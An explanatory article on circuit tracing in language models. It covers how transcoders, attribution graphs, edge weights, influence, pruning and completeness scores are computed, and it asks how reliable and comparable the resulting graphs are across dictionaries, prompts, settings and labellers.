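# Reliability and comparability of circuit tracing in language models

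## What circuit tracing is and what can differ between two traces

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output on a given prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are pieces of the prompt, internal features of the model and candidate outputs, and whose arrows are the calculated effects of one node on another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a neural network performs by examining its internals. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it at the AI company Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a small 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues described an open-source version in *circuit-tracer* (2025), for models whose weights anyone can download. In a joint review by several research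 groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs that users had generated on the public website Neuronpedia.

People use such graphs to draw conclusions about how a model arrived at an answer, or about how two models differ, for instance a model before and after extra training. Both kinds of conclusion depend on how much of a graph comes from the model and how much from the tool.

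### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A program writes a sentence by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

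Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its output to the vector it received. In simplified form, with *x* for the vector at one token, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

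- *x*(mid) = *x*(in) + attention output
- *x*(out) = *x*(mid) + MLP(*x*(mid))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, researchers can split the vector at any depth into the contributions of all the earlier parts of the model, and circuit tracing depends on this decomposition.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, called its attention pattern, and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and a neuron's value on a given input is its activation.

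Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in all these matrices, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one of those steps. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text, for example to turn a base model, which continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing only the seed gives a different run of the same recipe. The auxiliary networks used in circuit tracing are also trained and have their own seeds.

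### From neurons to features

A typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated things. Following a computation neuron by neuron therefore mostly fails to explain it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for why single neurons in large models are so hard to interpret, and demonstrated the mechanism in very small networks. They trained these networks to compress a list of artificial features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. In one case, five features had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap makes one active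 feature look like faint activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the faint signal. Elhage and colleagues leave open how far the toy result carries over to real networks.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this packing. It takes the activations at one place in the model, expands them into a much longer list of numbers (often 32 times as long or more, according to Hanna and colleagues), and rebuilds the original activations from that list. It is trained to do this accurately with only a few active (nonzero) entries on any given token. Each entry stands for a learned direction in the model's activations, called a feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. Many features correspond to concepts people can recognise.

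A transcoder is built much like an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output. It therefore imitates a step of computation, whereas an autoencoder describes what is present at one place in the model. This matters for tracing because two autoencoder features at different depths are still connected through an MLP's neurons, and the strength of that connection changes from input to input. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether English surnames would do the same. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation on that prompt multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for every prompt.

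The change of target doesn't seem to make features much harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with transcoder features, hold the attention patterns at their values from the original model, and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the logits. The part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce becomes an error node in the graph, with outgoing edges but no incoming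 ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they finally prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

### Reliability, faithfulness and comparability

Tracing is reliable if tracing the same thing again gives the same graph. The second trace may be an exact rerun, or it may change something that shouldn't matter, such as the transcoder's seed. Faithfulness is how well the graph matches the original model, since strictly the graph describes only the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues test what they call mechanistic faithfulness by changing a feature's value and checking whether the original model responds as the substitute does. Comparability applies only when there are two models, and their graphs are comparable if differences between the graphs can be read as differences between the models.

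A trace can be reliable without being faithful to the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model decides whether a two-digit number is odd or even, and one of its MLP layers does this from the last digit alone. Someone trains a transcoder on that layer with the numbers 10 to 99, and the transcoder learns ninety features, one per number. It reproduces the layer's output without any error. The graph for 48 has a "48" feature with an arrow to "even", and every repeated trace gives the same graph because no step of the calculation is random. But the model contains nothing that detects 48 as such. Erasing the tens digit from the model's internal vector would reveal the mistake. The "48" feature would switch off because it needs both digits, and according to the graph the model should then stop answering "even", but it would still give that answer.

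Something similar may happen with real transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of addition consist largely of lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. They worry that transcoders "shatter" a geometric structure into pieces. Ameisen and colleagues see more agreement between the two accounts, but they accept that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the one it imitates.

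Disagreement between two graphs doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, because both may be adequate descriptions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that several different circuits (the field's general term for subnetworks that explain a behaviour) can each reproduce a model's behaviour without error. Even two reliable, faithful graphs can be useless for comparing models if they use separate dictionaries and nobody knows which features in one correspond to which in the other.

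### What may change between two traces

Between one trace and the next, any of these may differ:

- the dictionary
- the prompt
- the extraction settings
- the person or program that labels the features
- the model itself

Many models have more than one available dictionary. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package page for a modified copy of the open-source library, lists three for Google's Gemma-2 2B: one set of per-layer transcoders and two CLTs of different sizes. The choice can alter the apparent number of steps in a computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. The CLT collapsed the whole chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does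 build up the Copenhagen signal step by step, the graph omits those steps.

The prompt matters because each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds in general. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove this dependence on the prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studies an older family of methods that score connections over a whole set of prompts, and reports that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits.

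Extraction settings are the values that a user sets or leaves at their defaults when running the program. By default, the open-source library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Pruning has separate thresholds for nodes and edges. Hanna and colleagues set the edge threshold to 0.95 in their worked example, while the default that PyPI lists for the modified copy is 0.98, so two people who each use the value they are given will prune differently. The pruning threshold can greatly change the size of the resulting graph. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at their default of 0.8 and 27 at 0.7.

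The next step is to interpret the features. Ameisen and colleagues label them largely by hand, using examples of text on which each feature is active, and manually group similar features into supernodes. They found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they still made mistakes in arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to catch. For example, they took a feature that detects "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one that represents "a sum ending in 5". Two labellers could therefore interpret the same graph differently. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling by using a language model to describe groups of features based on what drives them and what they promote. This removes the individual analyst's judgement, but the language model introduces some variation of its own.

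The last item is the model, which should be the only one that changes in a comparison of models. Keeping the others fixed is hard. If a researcher compares a base model with its fine-tuned version and trains a new transcoder for the latter, the dictionary changes along with the model. If the researcher reuses the old transcoder, the dictionary stays fixed but may fit the fine-tuned model less well, and a poorer fit also changes the graph. One of the demonstrations listed on PyPI takes the second approach, applying transcoders from the base version of Gemma-2 2B to the instruction-tuned version.

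The broadest measurements of how much such choices matter together come from circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers, so they suggest caution about transcoder graphs but don't measure them directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. They distinguish between variance, which is how much the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts, and robustness, which is how stable it is when the analyst's methods and settings change. Across three small models, they found that changing either the prompts or the analysis gave substantially different circuits, and they conclude that a circuit depends on the whole procedure as well as the model.

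*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven kinds of choice at once, with every option taken from published software. It traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it spreads. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The most influential choice was the metric for scoring a circuit, but even with that metric fixed, 59.4% of pairs still differed.

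In Mahale, 27% of circuit pairs disagreed, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits do carry information about the model. The choices that most changed a circuit's size had little to do with the choice that most changed the conclusion, so standardising whatever makes graphs look different could still leave conflicting answers. The study covers one model and one task, and its "seed" only selects the prompts, so it does not test the effect of retraining.

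### What "the method succeeded" can mean

Reports of success with circuit tracing can refer to achievements of very different difficulty. When Anthropic announced the open-source tools, it separately listed generating graphs, annotating them, and testing hypotheses by changing feature values. A researcher can generate a graph without managing to annotate it, or annotate it without successfully testing a hypothesis.

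Producing a graph is nearly automatic. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that each graph took seconds for the smallest of the Alibaba Qwen-3 models it traced and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

A tracing program can produce a graph that people can't interpret. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could follow the refusal back to its origin. A readable graph can also leave out the step that matters. When asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, the model picked option B, and the graph traced this to a feature for text that follows a "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed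 and doesn't explain.

Confirmation by intervention is the most demanding standard, and it too comes in degrees. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. In most of these tests, they changed whole groups of features at once and looked at the direction of the effect. They also often tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the strongest result. Such tests support the overall structure of a graph but leave most of its individual arrows untested.

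## Tracing one acronym from transcoder to attribution graph

Each arrow in an attribution graph represents a precisely defined number. Ameisen and colleagues introduce its calculation by giving their 18-layer research model a prompt about a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model continues with "DAG", completing the acronym NDAG. The model's vocabulary handles capitals with a special "Caps Lock" token, so the output the graph explains is actually the single token "dag".

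The finished graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" or "say _A". These raise the logit, partly through a "say DAG" feature. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at its start also raise the logit. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

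The boxes in the simplified diagram are supernodes. Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. One box can represent all three because on this prompt it only matters that the word starts with a D, and they all have positive edges to the same later nodes. The "say D_" box contains six features and the "say _A" box only one.

The core of the calculation comes from Dunefsky and colleagues, who worked with a separate transcoder for each layer. They start from one feature, find the few earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those until the paths reach a chosen length. They then merge the strongest paths into a circuit. Because this greedy search discards weak contributions at every step, it can lose a feature whose influence is spread over many small paths. Ameisen and colleagues extended the analysis to cross-layer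 transcoders, added error nodes, and replaced the greedy search with pruning that takes the whole graph into account.

### Training the transcoder

Let *x*(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) the output of the original model's MLP at that layer. The cross-layer transcoder has an encoder matrix *E*(ℓ) for each layer, and a decoder matrix *D*(k→ℓ) for each pair of layers in which k is not later than ℓ. It computes two things:

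- feature activations: *a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))
- reconstructed MLP output: *ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

Each row of an encoder matrix belongs to one feature. Multiplying that row by the residual stream gives the feature's pre-activation, a single number. JumpReLU leaves that number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line adds up what features at layer ℓ and earlier layers write to layer ℓ. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

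Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- reconstruction loss = the sum over layers of ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖²
- sparsity loss = λ × the sum over all features of tanh(c × ‖*D*ᵢ‖ × *a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants that the researcher chooses. Tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger barely increases the penalty, so the penalty roughly counts active features. Without the decoder length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate, with no change in the output.

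Dunefsky and colleagues use a simpler penalty, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant, so a strongly active feature is penalised more than a weakly active one. They trained transcoders on GPT2-small and two Pythia models, substituted each for the MLP layer it imitates, and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. At a given sparsity, the transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders. The comparison may favour the transcoders a little, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for both.

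No theory fixes the right value of λ. A higher value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 (the average number of features active per token) in the low hundreds, because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. It has an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

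### Rewriting the model for one prompt

Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder produces what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. It isn't accurate enough to study in place of the original, because each layer's small error changes the input to the next layer and the errors build up. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

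They therefore build a local replacement model, a new one for every prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its residual stream, MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. (Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. The denominator is that measure.)
2. Apply the transcoder to the recorded residual stream to get the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP outputs.
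3. At every layer and token, subtract the reconstruction from the recorded MLP output, and keep the difference as a constant error.
4. Put the pieces together, with each MLP output equal to the reconstruction plus its error, and with the recorded attention patterns and denominators as fixed numbers.

The fourth step makes the effects between features linear, so that doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect and the effects of several features add up. A transformer is normally nonlinear in three places: the MLPs, attention and normalisation. In the original MLP, the effect of one input depends on all the others. The local replacement model replaces the MLP with the transcoder, whose only nonlinear step is the threshold on each feature. Attention is nonlinear because the model computes the attention weights from the same vectors that it then moves. The local replacement model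 holds these weights constant, so a head multiplies each vector by a constant matrix and a constant weight. Normalisation divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector, and the local replacement model holds that number constant too.

Suppose an attention head at the end of the acronym prompt gives "Digital" a weight of 0.4. If that weight stayed fixed and a "Digital" feature became twice as strong, the head would carry over twice as much of it. In the freely running model, the stronger feature might also change the weight. The graph includes the increase in what the head carries over but leaves out any change in the weight.

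A target feature's pre-activation is a linear function of the earlier activations, but its activation is not, because the feature can still switch on or off at its threshold.

### Calculating an edge

The graph has four types of node: token embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input), active features, error nodes and output logits. A feature active at two tokens counts as two nodes. Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and logits.

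For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge weight is

edge(s→t) = *a*(s) × *w*(s→t), where *w*(s→t) = the sum over layers ℓ of *d*(s, ℓ)ᵀ *J*(ℓ→t) *e*(t).

In this formula, *a*(s) is the source's activation, *d*(s, ℓ) is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer ℓ, and *e*(t) is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The Jacobian *J*(ℓ→t) is a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the residual stream at the target's token and layer for a small change at the source's token and layer ℓ, with the attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs all held fixed. The edge weight is therefore the source's activation multiplied by how much of what the source writes arrives in the direction the target reads.

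The frozen Jacobian is a sum over every route from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a route either stays at the same token, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head to a later token. The head multiplies the vector by its fixed attention weight and by a matrix that determines what it copies. The edges from "Digital" to "say D_" rely on routes through attention heads because the two sets of features are active at different tokens.

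As an invented example of one route, suppose the "Digital" feature has an activation of 5 and the head's attention weight is 0.4, as before. Suppose also that the head transforms the feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with the encoder vector of "say D_" is 1.5. The route then contributes 5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 3 to the edge. Other heads and layers add contributions, some negative.

When both features are at the same token and the route involves no attention, the fixed connection strength that Dunefsky and colleagues derived is the dot product of the source feature's decoder vector and the target feature's encoder vector. They use it to study features without example text, for instance by calculating how strongly each vocabulary token would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens were name fragments such as "owsky",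 "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects mainly Polish surnames.

However, these fixed connections can't replace the graphs for individual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a "say a game name" feature by their fixed weights, many of the strongest led to features with no clear relation to games. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two of them can have a large weight between them but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant proportion of even the most extreme positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. A graph for one prompt leaves out such connections because it contains only features that are active on that prompt.

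Since everything between features is linear, a target's incoming edges add up exactly to its pre-activation:

pre-activation(t) = the sum over all earlier nodes s of edge(s→t).

If a transcoder's encoder and decoder include constant bias terms, as in those of Dunefsky and colleagues, the right-hand side of the equation also needs a constant. Each edge weight is the amount that edge contributes to a feature's pre-activation, so an edge of 3 into a feature with a pre-activation of 4 supplies three quarters of it. The sum includes error nodes, so the graph also shows the unexplained part of the computation. A path traced backwards from the output stops when it reaches an error node.

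The program handles one target at a time. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, a single backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives in a neural network) from a target's input gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on that target. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features, which increases with prompt length. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the logits and always process the most influential remaining node next. They stop at a fixed number of nodes and treat the rest as errors.

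### What changes with per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder writes only to the MLP output of the layer where it reads. The reconstruction at layer ℓ uses the features of layer ℓ alone, and the sum over layers in the edge formula shrinks to a single term:

edge(s→t) = *a*(s) × *d*(s)ᵀ *J*(s→t) *e*(t).

The local replacement model, the error nodes and all the later steps stay the same. The graphs differ because information often has to pass through more features to reach the output. Ameisen and colleagues connect this with a known property of transformers: in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with every layer. Normalisation then shrinks what an early layer wrote relative to what later layers add, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification as a series of similar features, like the chain of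 Copenhagen features, whereas a single cross-layer feature can do all of it.

On the Copenhagen analogy, the average path from a token to the output has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. Longer paths are riskier to analyze because an analyst who misses one feature cannot trace the path back any further.

Cross-layer transcoders also need more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The ratio is about half the number of layers in the model, or roughly nine for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI processor. Training one with 5 million features for Gemma-2 9B would take about 3,844 hours.

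### Influence

An edge gives only a direct effect. To find out how much a node matters to the output, Ameisen and colleagues add up its effects along every path:

1. Put all the edge weights in a matrix with one row per target and one column per source, and replace each weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. Call the result *A*.
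3. Compute *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
4. Average the rows of *B* that belong to logits, weighting each by the logit's probability. The result is one influence value per node.

Each power of *A* covers paths of one length. An entry of *A*² sums the strengths of all two-step paths between two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The series ends by itself because edges only run forward through the model. (The appendix pseudocode multiplies *B* by the logit weights from the right. With targets in the rows, this would give every node an influence of zero, so the verbal definition in step 4 is the one to follow.)

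Taking absolute values discards the difference between promoting and suppressing. A feature that suppresses "DAG" gets the same influence as one that promotes it equally strongly, and two opposite effects that cancel in the model still both count. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which would give different influence values from the same graph. The definition of influence also varies between papers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines it as a signed quantity and takes absolute values only when ranking features.

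An invented graph with one token, one feature F, one logit and two error nodes shows the arithmetic. F receives 3 from the token and 1 from error node 1, so its pre-activation is 4. If that exceeds the threshold, its activation is also 4. With a connection strength of 1, F then sends 4 to the logit, which also receives 1 from error node 2.

| Node | Inputs after normalisation | Influence on the logit |
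|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 token, 0.25 error node 1 | 0.8 |
| Token | none | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| Error node 1 | none | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Error node 2 | none | 0.2 |
| Logit | 0.8 F, 0.2 error node 2 | 0 (no outgoing edges) |

The influences add up to 1.8 rather than 1 because the token and error node 1 act on the logit only through F, so F's influence includes theirs and the sum counts them twice. The influences of the token and the two error nodes, where the paths begin, add up to 1.

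### Pruning

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until their combined influence reaches a set share of the total, 80% by default. It then recalculates the influences in the smaller graph and prunes the edges the same way, with a default share of 98%. An edge's score is its normalised weight multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to. A logit has no influence of its own, so the edge step uses its probability instead. Together the two steps typically remove about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep important paths while leaving a graph that people can interpret.

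In the small example, F accounts for 0.8 of the total of 1.8, or 44%, and the token brings the running total to 78%. Adding either error node would bring it to 89%. The pseudocode keeps nodes only while the total is at or below the threshold, so it would keep F and the token and drop both errors, leaving a chain from token to feature to logit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead keeps the smallest set of features that reaches its threshold. Applied to all the nodes here at 80%, that rule would also keep one error node, and the choice between them would be arbitrary because they tie. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, this difference at the threshold hardly matters.

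The chain is only a partial explanation, because 40% of the influence on the logit started at error nodes. To avoid making a pruned graph look more complete than it is, Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score it. For another acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group", the completeness score falls from 0.87 at a node threshold of 0.95 to 0.83 at 0.9, 0.70 at the default of 0.8, and 0.58 at 0.7. The model, transcoder and prompt are the same in all four cases, so the scores of two graphs are comparable only at the same threshold.

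### The replacement and completeness scores

Both scores measure how much of a graph the features account for and how much the errors do. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which calculates them for graphs of whole conversations, restates the definitions in words:

- The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths to the logits that run from the input tokens entirely through features, with each path counted by its strength.
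- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's direct inputs that come from features or tokens and not from error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the logits.

Error nodes can only be at the start of a path, so the replacement score is the total influence of the tokens. In an unpruned graph, this equals the tokens' share of the combined influence of tokens and errors. In the small example, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6.

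The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of F's input that comes from the token, 0.75, and the fraction of the logit's input that comes from F, 0.8. F's weight is its influence, 0.8. For the logit's weight, we follow the appendix's convention for edges and use its probability. With a single logit we can set this to 1, since a smaller value would scale both weights equally and cancel out. The score is then (0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 1) = 1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78. If the logit kept its calculated influence of zero, it would drop out of the average and the score would be 0.75. An unweighted average of 0.75 and 0.8 also rounds to 0.78, so the rounded score can't be used to check whether a program has applied the weights.

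Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives more "partial credit" than the replacement score. Completeness is calculated from each node's direct inputs separately, so an error that enters early in a chain lowers only one node's score. The replacement score depends on each whole path back to its start. If every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score falls from 0.8 after one step to 0.64 after two and 0.33 after five.

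The definitions imply an exact relation between the two. The total influence of the error nodes is the sum, over all nodes with inputs, of the node's weight times the share of its input that comes from errors. Completeness divides this same sum by the total of the weights, and that total equals the average number of steps on a path traced back from the logit to wherever it starts. Hence

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average path length.

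In the small example, a fifth of the influence takes one step and the rest takes two, so the average number of steps is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Dividing 0.4 by that average gives the missing 0.22. Since no path is shorter than one step, completeness cannot be lower than the replacement score.

This relation helps in comparing transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones. The replacement scores are much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37. The formula gives an average path length of about 2.0 steps in the cross-layer graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. The average node is explained almost equally well in both graphs, and most of the gap in replacement score comes from the per-layer graph's longer paths.

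Scores with the same names can also measure different things. In the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the Neuronpedia versions count only the features that someone has placed in groups, so these scores depend on the grouping as well as on the transcoder.

### Which steps give the same result every time

Once the model, dictionary, prompt and settings are fixed, they fully determine the activations, errors, frozen attention patterns, edge weights, influences, scores and pruned graph. Sampling can affect only the choice of output token to trace, as when Ameisen and colleagues sampled the completion "DAG".

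Besides the pruning thresholds and the number of logits, the settings include a limit on feature nodes. The package page for a modified copy of the library by Hanna and colleagues lists a default of 7,500, which can cut off part of the graph on a long prompt. This copy also lets the user choose the numerical precision. Lower precision means coarser rounding, which could switch a feature close to its threshold from active to inactive, so an exact rerun should use the same precision and preferably the same hardware.

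Transcoders trained with different random seeds learn different dictionaries of features, so chance affects every step that follows training. After tracing, researchers use their judgement to label and group the features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping with clustering, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

On the traced prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence about mechanism. Each MLP output in the local model is *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*), which equals *y* for any *ŷ*. Even a transcoder whose features never activated would produce an exact match, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output.

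The two scores would expose that transcoder, since so much of the influence would start at errors. They can't detect one that reconstructs the MLPs perfectly by a different method. The invented transcoder that memorised the numbers from 10 to 99 instead of using the last digit leaves no errors, so both its scores are 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point. The functions *x*² and 4*x* − 4 both equal 4 at *x* = 2, but at *x* = 5 they equal 25 and 16. Telling them apart requires moving away from the point where they agree, which for a language model means intervening on a feature.

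Even then, part of the agreement is automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. With attention frozen, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the edge from A to B already measures what A's decoder vector adds to B's input. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether C and the token then respond as the graph predicts.

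## How often Anthropic's graphs and their open replications explain an output

The strictest check on a transcoder is to run it in place of the model's MLPs, without error terms or frozen attention. In this test, the largest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts.

The prompts were random short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. One passage ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The 50% figure is not an estimate for ordinary text because the prompts were filtered based on the model's predictions. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, which probably lowers the match rate, while requiring a correct prediction may raise it.

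The match rate rises with the number of features, which ranged from 300,000 to 10 million, and is higher for cross-layer than for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues also tried a baseline that needs no training, in which they kept the model's own neurons and set every activation below a cutoff to zero. Strong neuron activations are easier to interpret than weak ones, so raising the cutoff makes the substitute easier to read but less accurate. On their measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons at any cutoff.

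The share of prompts with a good graph could be higher or lower than 50%. The transcoder can match the original model's token without anyone being able to follow how it got there. When the tokens differ, the graph may still be useful because it comes from the local replacement model, which has the errors added back.

### Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the only direct estimate in Anthropic's two original papers of how often the graphs explain an output. They traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on many kinds of task and report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They say the share is difficult to quantify precisely, and they don't give the number of prompts or define "satisfying". The researchers developed the method, chose the prompts and judged the results themselves.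 Another team with other prompts or a stricter standard for insight could arrive at a very different share.

The published case studies come from the attempts that succeeded, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any intervention, and tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the cases. This makes it less likely that they picked cases because the tests came out well. The case studies can show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

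In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they investigated, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature. The same ambiguity would arise in comparing two models if only one's graph contained planning features.

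Reading graphs is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts for their automatic scores. At one to two hours each, reading those graphs would take a person 260 to 520 hours, not counting validation.

### What the interventions tested

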